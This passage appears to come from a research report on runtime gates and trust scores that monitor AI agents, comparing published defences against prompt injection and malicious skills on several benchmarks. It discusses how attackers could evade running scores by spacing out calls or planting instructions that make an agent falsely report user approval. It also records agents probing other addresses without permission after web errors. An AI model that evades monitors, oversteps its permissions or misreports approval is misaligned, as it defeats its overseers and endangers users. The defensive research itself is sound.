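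If an agent acts in seconds, the gate should restrict it quickly and wait longer before releasing it. The gate could require approval for outgoing messages as soon as the score crosses a threshold, because this causes an honest user little inconvenience. If it has to wait before imposing a harsher mode, it should hold payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to reverse in the meantime. The monitored state in the network system lacks this protection because the tool can still change settings.

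Cancelling a pending restriction is also riskier if harmless calls can quickly raise the score, because a drifting agent could make a series of them and then resume drifting. The network system is less exposed to this because its penalties for anomalies fade with time, so extra calls don't speed up recovery.

Lockdown can last for a minimum time or a minimum number of calls, but an agent can easily meet either requirement alone. It can wait five minutes without doing anything, or make 20 harmless calls in a few seconds. Requiring both is more demanding, but meeting both still doesn't prove that the cause of the drift has gone.

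Sharma and colleagues double the observation period each time a tool loses all its permissions again, from 7 days to 14, 28 and finally 56. A coding agent might instead wait one minute, then two, four and eight. Longer waits discourage repeated drift, but they also penalise agents whose ordinary work keeps triggering the same false alarm. A lockdown that a reviewer finds to be false should not lengthen the next one.

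The network system also keeps a tool's full penalty for reaching equipment outside its declared scope until an operator acknowledges the violation or a quarantine period ends. Penalties for less serious anomalies fade gradually. A monitor for agents could likewise let the penalty for a mistyped path fade but keep the penalty for trying to read credentials until someone has reviewed the attempt.

### What a reviewer needs to release an agent

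A reviewer deciding whether to release an agent needs to see the calls that produced its score, the original task and the effects of its actions so far. In the example session, a message that trust has fallen to 0.299 would be almost useless. With a list of the 40 files and the results of the agent's earlier search, the reviewer could check whether the agent was tracing callers. The reviewer would also need the three refused requests and the text the agent read just before the first refused request, in case that text contained a planted instruction.

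The record of these calls has to be reliable. AgentCap creates each decision and its audit record in the same step, so the record contains the reason for a refusal rather than a later reconstruction. PRISM links its log entries with cryptographic hashes, short codes calculated from the contents, so a later change to an entry breaks the chain. Li found that checking a 200-entry log took less than 9 milliseconds. The check can reveal tampering but not prevent it. PRISM also keeps enforcing its rules if part of the logging system fails, so a missing entry doesn't prove that nothing happened.

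The reviewer should get the task in the user's own words, because an agent that has followed a planted instruction may describe the attacker's goal as part of its job. Suppose an agent looked for credentials while fixing a failing test. It may have had an honest reason if the test connects to a cloud service, but that is much less likely if the test only checks a calculation.

Sharma and colleagues' system records the values before and after every configuration change. When a tool loses trust, the system collects the tool's actions from the previous 72 hours and traces which services depend on the equipment the tool changed. In their example, it finds 847 changes at 12 radio cells, which affect three virtual networks. Operators can then reverse the most important changes first instead of undoing everything.

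This search covers only actions that write or execute something. It would miss the 40 reads in the example session, which could have exposed passwords. A reviewer of a coding agent also needs to know which files the agent read and what it sent out. In a long job, drift may also have started more than 72 hours earlier, so the search should go back to the first suspicious event where possible.

The reviewer's next step depends on the cause. If a project file contains a planted instruction, someone should remove the instruction and start a new session, because the old agent still has it in its context. If the alarm was false, the reviewer should restore the agent's permissions and undo the alarm's effect on the score. Otherwise, the next small anomaly could lock the agent down again. Most flagged sessions may prove harmless, as they did at Snowflake, so reviewers need this information in a form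 they can check quickly.

### Deferred decisions

A reviewer often needs to judge only a single action rather than the whole agent. ClawSentry can allow an action, block it, or defer it to a person, who inspects the evidence and decides whether the action may go ahead.

Deferring the payment instead of refusing it would solve the problem of the unpaid bill, because the user could check the recipient and amount and approve it. The agent would finish its task with a trust score of 0.56, without having to make 79 more calls first. But the gate must not count the deferral as an anomaly, or the score would fall while the user was deciding.

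Deferral works only if someone is available to answer. Wang and colleagues ran their benchmarks without an operator, so they treated every deferred action as blocked. They consider the task success rates they measured a lower limit for supervised use, because a person could have approved some of the legitimate actions. This is plausible, but a person could also approve a malicious action, which would raise the attack success rate. The benchmarks did not measure how well people make these decisions.

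An operator who leaves an agent running overnight may not answer its requests until morning. If a request for a payment or deletion goes unanswered, the safest default is to block it. The agent could continue with unrelated work in the meantime, which would lose less work than ending the session.

### Who can widen permissions

Attackers can target the release procedure itself. If an agent could regain its permissions by reporting that the user had approved, an attacker could plant an instruction to make that false report. ClawSentry's rule that only operator channels can widen permissions also protects against this.

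An operator can use such a channel to record what a task needs, such as access to a particular output folder. Checking an action against this record can make ClawSentry's decision stricter, but it doesn't overturn a refusal by another safeguard. In the benchmarks, Wang and colleagues accepted declared file locations only after comparing the task's instructions with its tests. The declarations covered only reading the task's data and writing its results.

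Releases from lockdown need the same protection. The reviewer should approve them in a separate interface, not in a chat message that the agent passes on. Changes to thresholds need it too, because they can have the same effect as a release. In the network system, a new policy can return a restricted tool to full trust before the usual 14 days have passed if the operator has enabled automatic recovery.

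A release should also cover only what the reviewer has checked. For the unpaid bill, the reviewer should approve one payment of a stated amount to a named recipient, not access to payments for the rest of the session. PRISM's dashboard lets operators preview an exception before they apply it, and a separate tool can simulate a policy without affecting a running agent. An exception changes the policy, so an operator who adds one for a single task should remove it when the task ends.

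## Measured effects on attacks and on task completion

In published tests, complete defences stop most attacks and usually interfere little with ordinary work. The tests show much less about the effect of trust scores, because each defence combines its running score or count with other controls, such as fixed rules, argument checks or a review of add-ons. These controls can stop an attack before the score changes.

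### Planted instructions in tool results

Du and colleagues tested RATION on four benchmarks that plant instructions in the material an agent reads. DTap, the hardest, covers 14 fields of work and uses attacks that an automated attacker had refined against another agent. AgentDyn has open-ended tasks in which the agent must adjust its plan to what it finds. AgentDojo and ASB are older and more widely used. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for DTap and on the older GPT-4.1 for the other three. Each cell in the table below shows the result without a defence, then with RATION.

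| Benchmark | Attack success | Task success under attack | Task success without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

Task success under attack rose on every benchmark, probably because an agent that ignores the planted instruction is more likely to finish the user's work. Without an attack, RATION probably makes agents fail some open-ended tasks they would otherwise complete. The largest loss was five points on AgentDyn, which is three of its 60 tasks and within the margin of error of about 12 points. But when Du and colleagues repeated the whole test five times, average task success on AgentDyn fell from 69.3% to 61.7%, and the results varied by only about two points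 between runs.

The DTap results vary widely between fields. In customer service, attack success fell from 40.6% to 4.0%. In coding, it fell only from 69.7% to 35.3%, and task success under attack dropped from 97.5% to 85.4%. Other models were also easier to attack in coding than on average. With RATION, attackers still succeeded in 17.5% of coding runs against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in 50.0% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Du and colleagues note that RATION has less structure to check when a tool accepts free-form commands. This may partly explain the coding results, since coding agents rely heavily on the shell.

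RATION also increased total token use by about a third on AgentDyn and on DTap's telecom tasks, and by about half on AgentDojo.

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap with two OpenAI models on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions. They wrote a policy for each of AgentDojo's four domains, based on that domain's tools and tasks, and did not change the policies during the tests.

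| Benchmark and model | Attack success | Task success under attack | Task success lost without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0.00% | 75.68% → 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0.00% | 72.96% → 65.37% | 5.9 points |

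These results come from single runs, so we can't tell how much they vary between runs. The losses without an attack are based on few tasks. On AgentDojo, the loss of 7.2 points is seven of 97 tasks. For InjecAgent, Suresh and Gao built 51 clean cases from 17 user tasks, and the loss of 11.7 points is about six cases.

Three kinds of attack still succeeded against GPT-4o. The first aimed only to change the agent's written answer, which a gate on tool calls does not check. The second changed an argument that the policy had not marked as sensitive, and the third used a value from a field that the policy had not marked as untrusted. A better policy could stop the second and third kinds.

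Suresh and Gao report running 949 attacked AgentDojo cases, but their percentages do not fit that number. All seven non-zero AgentDojo percentages in the table's middle columns correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 629 (for example, 209/629 is 33.23%), and six of them don't match any whole number out of 949. The reductions may still be right, but they probably come from a smaller set of attacks than the paper states.

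Suresh and Gao report an attack success rate of 33.23% for undefended GPT-5.4 on AgentDojo, whereas Du and colleagues found 0.2% with the same model and benchmark version. The attack text, the model's settings or the surrounding software could explain the gap. Du and colleagues used GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo because so few attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 that a defence had almost nothing to stop. An operator whose agent already resists these attacks would gain far less from AgentCap than the fall from 33.23% to 0% suggests. But AgentDojo is a poor guide to GPT-5.4's overall resistance, as the undefended model still failed in 43.2% of attacked runs on ASB.

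### Comparison with stricter designs

Du and colleagues compared RATION with 13 other defences that don't retrain the model. Four of them restrict the agent especially tightly. CaMeL separates planning a task from reading untrusted material and controls how data moves between the two. Progent checks each tool call against rules about tools and their arguments. DRIFT also constrains the order of calls, but it can revise its rules during the session. Tool Filter selects a fixed set of tools before the agent reads anything. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate, then the task success rate without an attack, both in per cent.

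| Defence | DTap | AgentDyn | AgentDojo | ASB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 80.7 | 53.7 / 68.3 | 62.5 / 86.0 | 46.8 / 77.8 |
| CaMeL | 28.4 / 68.7 | 0.2 / 0.0 | 0.2 / 42.5 | 19.0 / 44.8 |
| Progent | 31.1 / 77.1 | 2.2 / 6.7 | 7.1 / 80.9 | 0.7 / 81.0 |
| DRIFT | 29.2 / 67.5 | 5.4 / 36.7 | 9.2 / 73.1 | 9.5 / 78.0 |
| Tool Filter | 11.2 / 29.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.4 / 34.5 | 9.5 / 56.8 |
| RATION | 16.5 / 80.4 | 1.4 / 63.3 | 0.0 / 83.6 | 0.0 / 80.0 |

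The stricter designs reduce task completion most on AgentDyn, where the agent often learns what it needs to do only after it has started. CaMeL and Tool Filter stop nearly every attack there, but the agent completes none of its ordinary tasks. On AgentDojo, where the agent can plan more of the work in advance, it keeps most of its usefulness under Progent and DRIFT.

RATION has an advantage over the other defences because it takes its limits and permitted tools from clean runs of other tasks in the same benchmark. A company with few past runs might get worse results. Du and colleagues also had to adapt some of the rival defences. Their version of CaMeL for DTap only approximates the original's data tracking, and on ASB they switched off the parts that need manual configuration. For Progent, they used policies written by a model rather than by a person who knows the application.

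On each benchmark's average, no other defence had both a lower attack success rate and a higher task success rate under attack than RATION. In DTap's coding tasks, however, two did. Twin Agent, which keeps the model that reads untrusted text away from the tools, had an attack success rate of 17.6% and a task success rate of 89.2% under attack. DataSentinel, which tries to detect planted text, had rates of 15.8% and 93.5%. RATION's rates were 35.3% and 85.4%, so it is not necessarily the best choice for a coding agent, despite its averages.

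Suresh and Gao also compared AgentCap with Progent on AgentDojo. With GPT-4o, the agent completed 78.35% of clean tasks under AgentCap and 68.04% under Progent. But Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's policies themselves, while a model generated Progent's, which may explain part of the gap. The two systems may also have faced different attacks, since Progent's task success rate under attack, 59.64%, corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 949 cases but not out of 629.

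Retraining the model can work as well as adding a gate. On AgentDojo, Du and colleagues compared RATION around a standard Llama 3.3 model with Meta SecAlign, a version of that model trained to resist planted instructions. The attack success rate was 25.3% with no defence, 3.4% with RATION, 1.9% with Meta SecAlign and 0.5% with both. Under attack, Meta SecAlign completed 82.2% of tasks, compared with 51.7% for the standard model with RATION. Du and colleagues attribute this gap to the standard model's tendency to produce badly formed tool calls.

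### Malicious skills

Wang and colleagues tested ClawSentry mainly on SkillsSafety, a benchmark of 155 cases in which an agent uses a skill that contains an attack. They ran five combinations of agent program and model, with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash as the safety reviewer.

| Agent program and model | Attack success | Task success with the malicious skill |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 44.5% → 12.50% | 38.7% → 25.66% |
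| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 41.8% → 15.03% | 42.6% → 30.07% |
| Claude Code, GLM-5.1 | 33.5% → 12.40% | 37.4% → 23.14% |
| Claude Code, MiniMax-2.7 | 34.2% → 9.09% | 20.6% → 15.58% |
| Kimi CLI, Kimi-K2.5 | 49.7% → 10.20% | 31.0% → 16.33% |

Wang and colleagues took the figures for unprotected agents from the benchmark's publication and did not rerun those tests, so part of each difference could come from changes in the software or test conditions. They describe the benchmark as constructed independently of ClawSentry, but eight of the ten ClawSentry authors also worked on the benchmark. None of the attacks was designed to get around ClawSentry.

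The protected results also leave out runs with technical faults. This matters most for GLM-5.1, for which only 121 of the 155 cases counted. In the unlikely event that the attacker would have succeeded in all 34 missing cases, the protected rate would have been 31.6%, barely below the unprotected 33.5%.

A smaller comparison is more convincing because Wang and colleagues ran both conditions themselves. On 60 SkillsSafety cases with Claude Code and MiniMax-M3, the attack success rate was 58.33% without a defence and 8.62% with ClawSentry. Claude-guardrails, a set of fixed rules that checks each tool call separately, only lowered the rate to 57.14%. ClawSentry's reduction of nearly 50 points is too large to blame on chance, even with only 60 cases.

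Wang and colleagues also used SkillInject, which has 180 attacks with openly malicious instructions and 139 that hide them in legitimate work. Across the same five combinations, ClawSentry reduced attack success rates from 18.75–35.26% to 4.09–6.02% for the open attacks and from 27.74–53.91% to 2.61–14.29% for the hidden ones. Task success with hidden attacks fell by less than one point for Codex with GPT-5.4, but by almost 15 points for Kimi CLI. A language model judged these results, whereas SkillsSafety uses fixed tests.

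ClawSentry interfered little when both the task and the skill were clean. Four of the combinations completed all 58 clean tasks without protection and 98.7% overall with it, or about three failures in some 230 runs. The agents always completed these tasks when unprotected, so the result is a poor guide to how often ClawSentry would disrupt harder or more unusual work. In a separate test, its package review wrongly blocked three or four of 53 clean skills (5.7–7.5%), depending on the reviewing model. That rate does not apply directly to the main runs, which used a different model.

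### The cost of blocking a malicious skill

When a skill is malicious, the task success rate can fall because of the skill itself or because the gate blocks useful actions. Wang and colleagues separated these effects by running the same 60 SkillsSafety tasks under four conditions, using Codex with GPT-5.4.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 26 of 60 | 43.3% |
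| Clean skill | 30 of 60 | 50.0% |
| Malicious skill without ClawSentry | 19 of 60 | 31.7% |
| Malicious skill with ClawSentry | 15 of 60 | 25.0% |

The agent completed 50.0% of tasks with a clean skill and 25.0% with a malicious skill and ClawSentry running. Blocking by ClawSentry accounts for only 6.7 points of that difference, or four tasks. Replacing the clean skill with the malicious one lowered completion by the other 18.3 points, even without ClawSentry.

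Overall, the protected agent completed four fewer tasks than the unprotected one. In the group of attacks that manipulate the agent's trust in its instructions, it completed five tasks and the unprotected agent three, because blocking the skill kept the agent on its assigned task in some sessions. Across three other groups, the protected agent completed six fewer tasks in total.

This test also treated every deferred call as refused, so the cost could be lower with a person available to approve legitimate calls.

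The 6.7-point figure is also imprecise. For the same agent and model, the published figures for the full benchmark fall by 13.0 points, from 38.7% to 25.66%, again with a malicious skill present in both conditions. The 60-task test has better-matched conditions, but the full benchmark results suggest that blocking could reduce task completion by about twice as much.

A perfect package review might do better than either result. If it rejected a malicious skill before the agent read any of it, the agent could work without a skill and perhaps complete close to 43.3% of the tasks. Wang and colleagues argue that the agent cannot reach this baseline once the session has started, because the skill has already influenced its plan by the time ClawSentry refuses an action.

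### Unsafe behaviour without an attacker

Du and colleagues' tests with web errors most closely resemble the unprompted overreach described at the start of the report. The undefended agent behaved unsafely in 10 of the 12 tasks with a missing web page and in 2 of the 18 with rejected requests. With RATION, the agent behaved unsafely in none of these tasks. DRIFT, the best alternative for the missing pages, allowed three unsafe runs.

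Du and colleagues attribute the improvement to RATION's running counts, because an agent that keeps looking for another route makes more calls than usual. This is plausible, but they did not repeat the test with the counts switched off. The user's request named a particular address, so an argument check could also have stopped the agent from probing others.

The sample is also small. A system that behaved unsafely in a fifth of such runs would still have about a 7% chance of getting through 12 without an incident. Du and colleagues measured task success only when there was no error, so we can't tell from the results whether the agent handled the missing page usefully or gave up.

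### How much the running score contributes

Du and colleagues switched on RATION's four types of control one at a time to find out which ones matter. The table shows by how many percentage points each addition lowered the attack success rate.

| Control, in the order added | DTap (telecom) | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on single actions, from the user's request | 25.1 | 31.3 |
| Limits on totals, from the user's request | 2.5 | 13.3 |
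| List of permitted tools, from past runs | 8.3 | 3.2 |
| Limits on calls and tokens, from past runs | 0.0 | 4.5 |
| Total reduction | 35.9 | 52.3 |

Most of RATION's protection came from checks that don't use the session's history, such as whether an email goes to the person the user named. The limits on calls and tokens, which are closest to a running risk score, contributed nothing on the telecom tasks and about 9% of the reduction on AgentDyn. RATION tracks each quantity separately and never combines them into a trust score.

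The limits may be more useful than these shares suggest. On AgentDyn, they reduced the attack success rate from 5.9% to 1.4%, stopping about three-quarters of the attacks that had got past the other controls. Du and colleagues also added the limits last, so if a fixed rule and a running limit would both stop an attack, only the rule is credited. Testing the limits alone, or all 16 combinations of the four controls, would give a fairer estimate.

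Controls that depend on earlier calls can also help without a risk score. Including the user's limits on totals, such as a maximum number of emails, these controls account for 34% of the reduction on AgentDyn and 7% on the telecom tasks. Most of that contribution comes from limits the user stated explicitly.

When Du and colleagues added the limits on calls and tokens, protection on AgentDyn improved, but task success fell from 63.6% to 57.3% under attack and from 70.0% to 63.3% without an attack. The second drop is only four tasks, but it suggests that even holding a call and asking the agent to reconsider can disrupt legitimate work. On the telecom tasks, both success rates rose slightly.

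Tests with attackers who know how RATION works also suggest that fixed checks matter more than the running counts. On the telecom tasks, the attacker could run each attack up to 200 times and revise it after every failure. The two automated attack methods raised the success rate from 6.4% to 12.0% and 15.7%. All of these successes relied on altered tool descriptions, and both rates fell to 1.2% when Du and colleagues restored the trusted descriptions, even though the attacker could still retry. This fixed check also stopped all the ordinary attacks that the running limits had missed.

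ClawSentry's package review made the largest measured contribution to its defence. When Wang and colleagues removed it in one test, the attack success rate rose from 12.73% to 23.73%. The review does not depend on a session score, because it inspects a skill before the agent first uses it. Removing the memory of refused actions, which is also separate from the score, had a smaller effect.

Wang and colleagues did not test ClawSentry without its score or without the score's session-history component. By design, the score mainly determines which calls get a closer review. Even if removing it let more attacks through, the cause could be that the reviewing model received fewer of the calls that needed review, rather than the loss of restrictions the score imposed directly.

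AgentCap's results are just as hard to attribute to its trust score. Suresh and Gao used five small scenarios to examine several of its controls, including the checks on where arguments come from and the rules for passing permissions between agents, but none of the scenarios isolates the trust score. In a separate test of different trust settings, they recorded how many anomalies led to the sandbox and whether one legitimate request was still allowed, but they did not measure attack success.

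The order of events in a typical attack suggests that the trust score contributed little to blocking attacks. When a planted instruction tells the agent to pay an attacker, AgentCap refuses the first attempt because the recipient's name comes only from untrusted text. The agent's trust score is still at its starting value of 0.8 at that point, so it can affect the result only if the agent tries again in a way that passes the other checks. Suresh and Gao do not report how often this happened or how many runs crossed a trust threshold. The score could also have caused some of the lost tasks, because an early refusal leaves the agent with too little trust for later payments.

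PRISM has less evidence behind it. Li's preliminary evaluation uses 110 hand-written cases and does not test PRISM without the risk it accumulates over a session, so the results cannot be attributed to that feature.

DynaTrust, which monitors messages between agents, provides the best direct evidence for keeping a running score, because it consistently blocked more attacks with its trust updates than without them. However, its scores also affect the agents' votes, so a gate that uses a score only to withdraw one agent's tools might benefit less.

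### A test that would isolate the score

A decisive test would run the same defence with and without its memory of suspicious events. Both versions would have to use the same model and settings, tasks, attack text, fixed rules, argument checks, package review and handling of deferred calls.

For some systems, this requires only a small change. In AgentCap, setting the penalty for an anomaly to zero would stop refusals from lowering trust. In ClawSentry, setting the weight of the session history to zero would remove only the history's contribution to the score. In PRISM, giving risk entries a lifetime of zero would stop each suspicious event from counting afterwards.

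The researchers would also need to separate the effect of the score from the effect of the lockdown. Removing an agent's network access will stop some attacks even if the sessions are chosen at random. A useful control group would therefore receive the same number of lockdowns, at similar points in the session, but in randomly chosen sessions. If random lockdowns stopped as many attacks as lockdowns triggered by the score, the score would add no useful information about which agents had drifted.

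Evaluations should also compare trust scores with a simple rule, such as a lockdown after the third refusal. Each method should have the same rate of false lockdowns on honest sessions. Otherwise, one could appear better only because its threshold is stricter.

The choice of attacks is just as important, because no score can improve the result if a fixed rule already blocks the one call an attack needs. The test should include attacks made up entirely of permitted calls, such as repeated restarts or a slow search through many files, and honest sessions with similar behaviour. It should also include attackers who know the scoring formula and can space out their actions, and runs long enough for old events to expire.

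Recording every control's decision on every call would help explain the results. For example, if an argument check blocked a payment, the log could show whether the trust score alone would have blocked it. Evaluators would still need runs without the score, because blocking a call changes what the agent does next.

Such a test would need many more runs than the existing ones. Wang and colleagues had fewer than 60 valid runs each with and without ClawSentry's memory of refused actions. They would have needed about 485 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference they found (12.73% compared with 19.30%) at the usual 5% significance level. The difference could be even smaller if a running score stops only the few attacks that get past good fixed rules. Reliably detecting a fall from 6% to 3%, for example, would take about 750 runs of each version.
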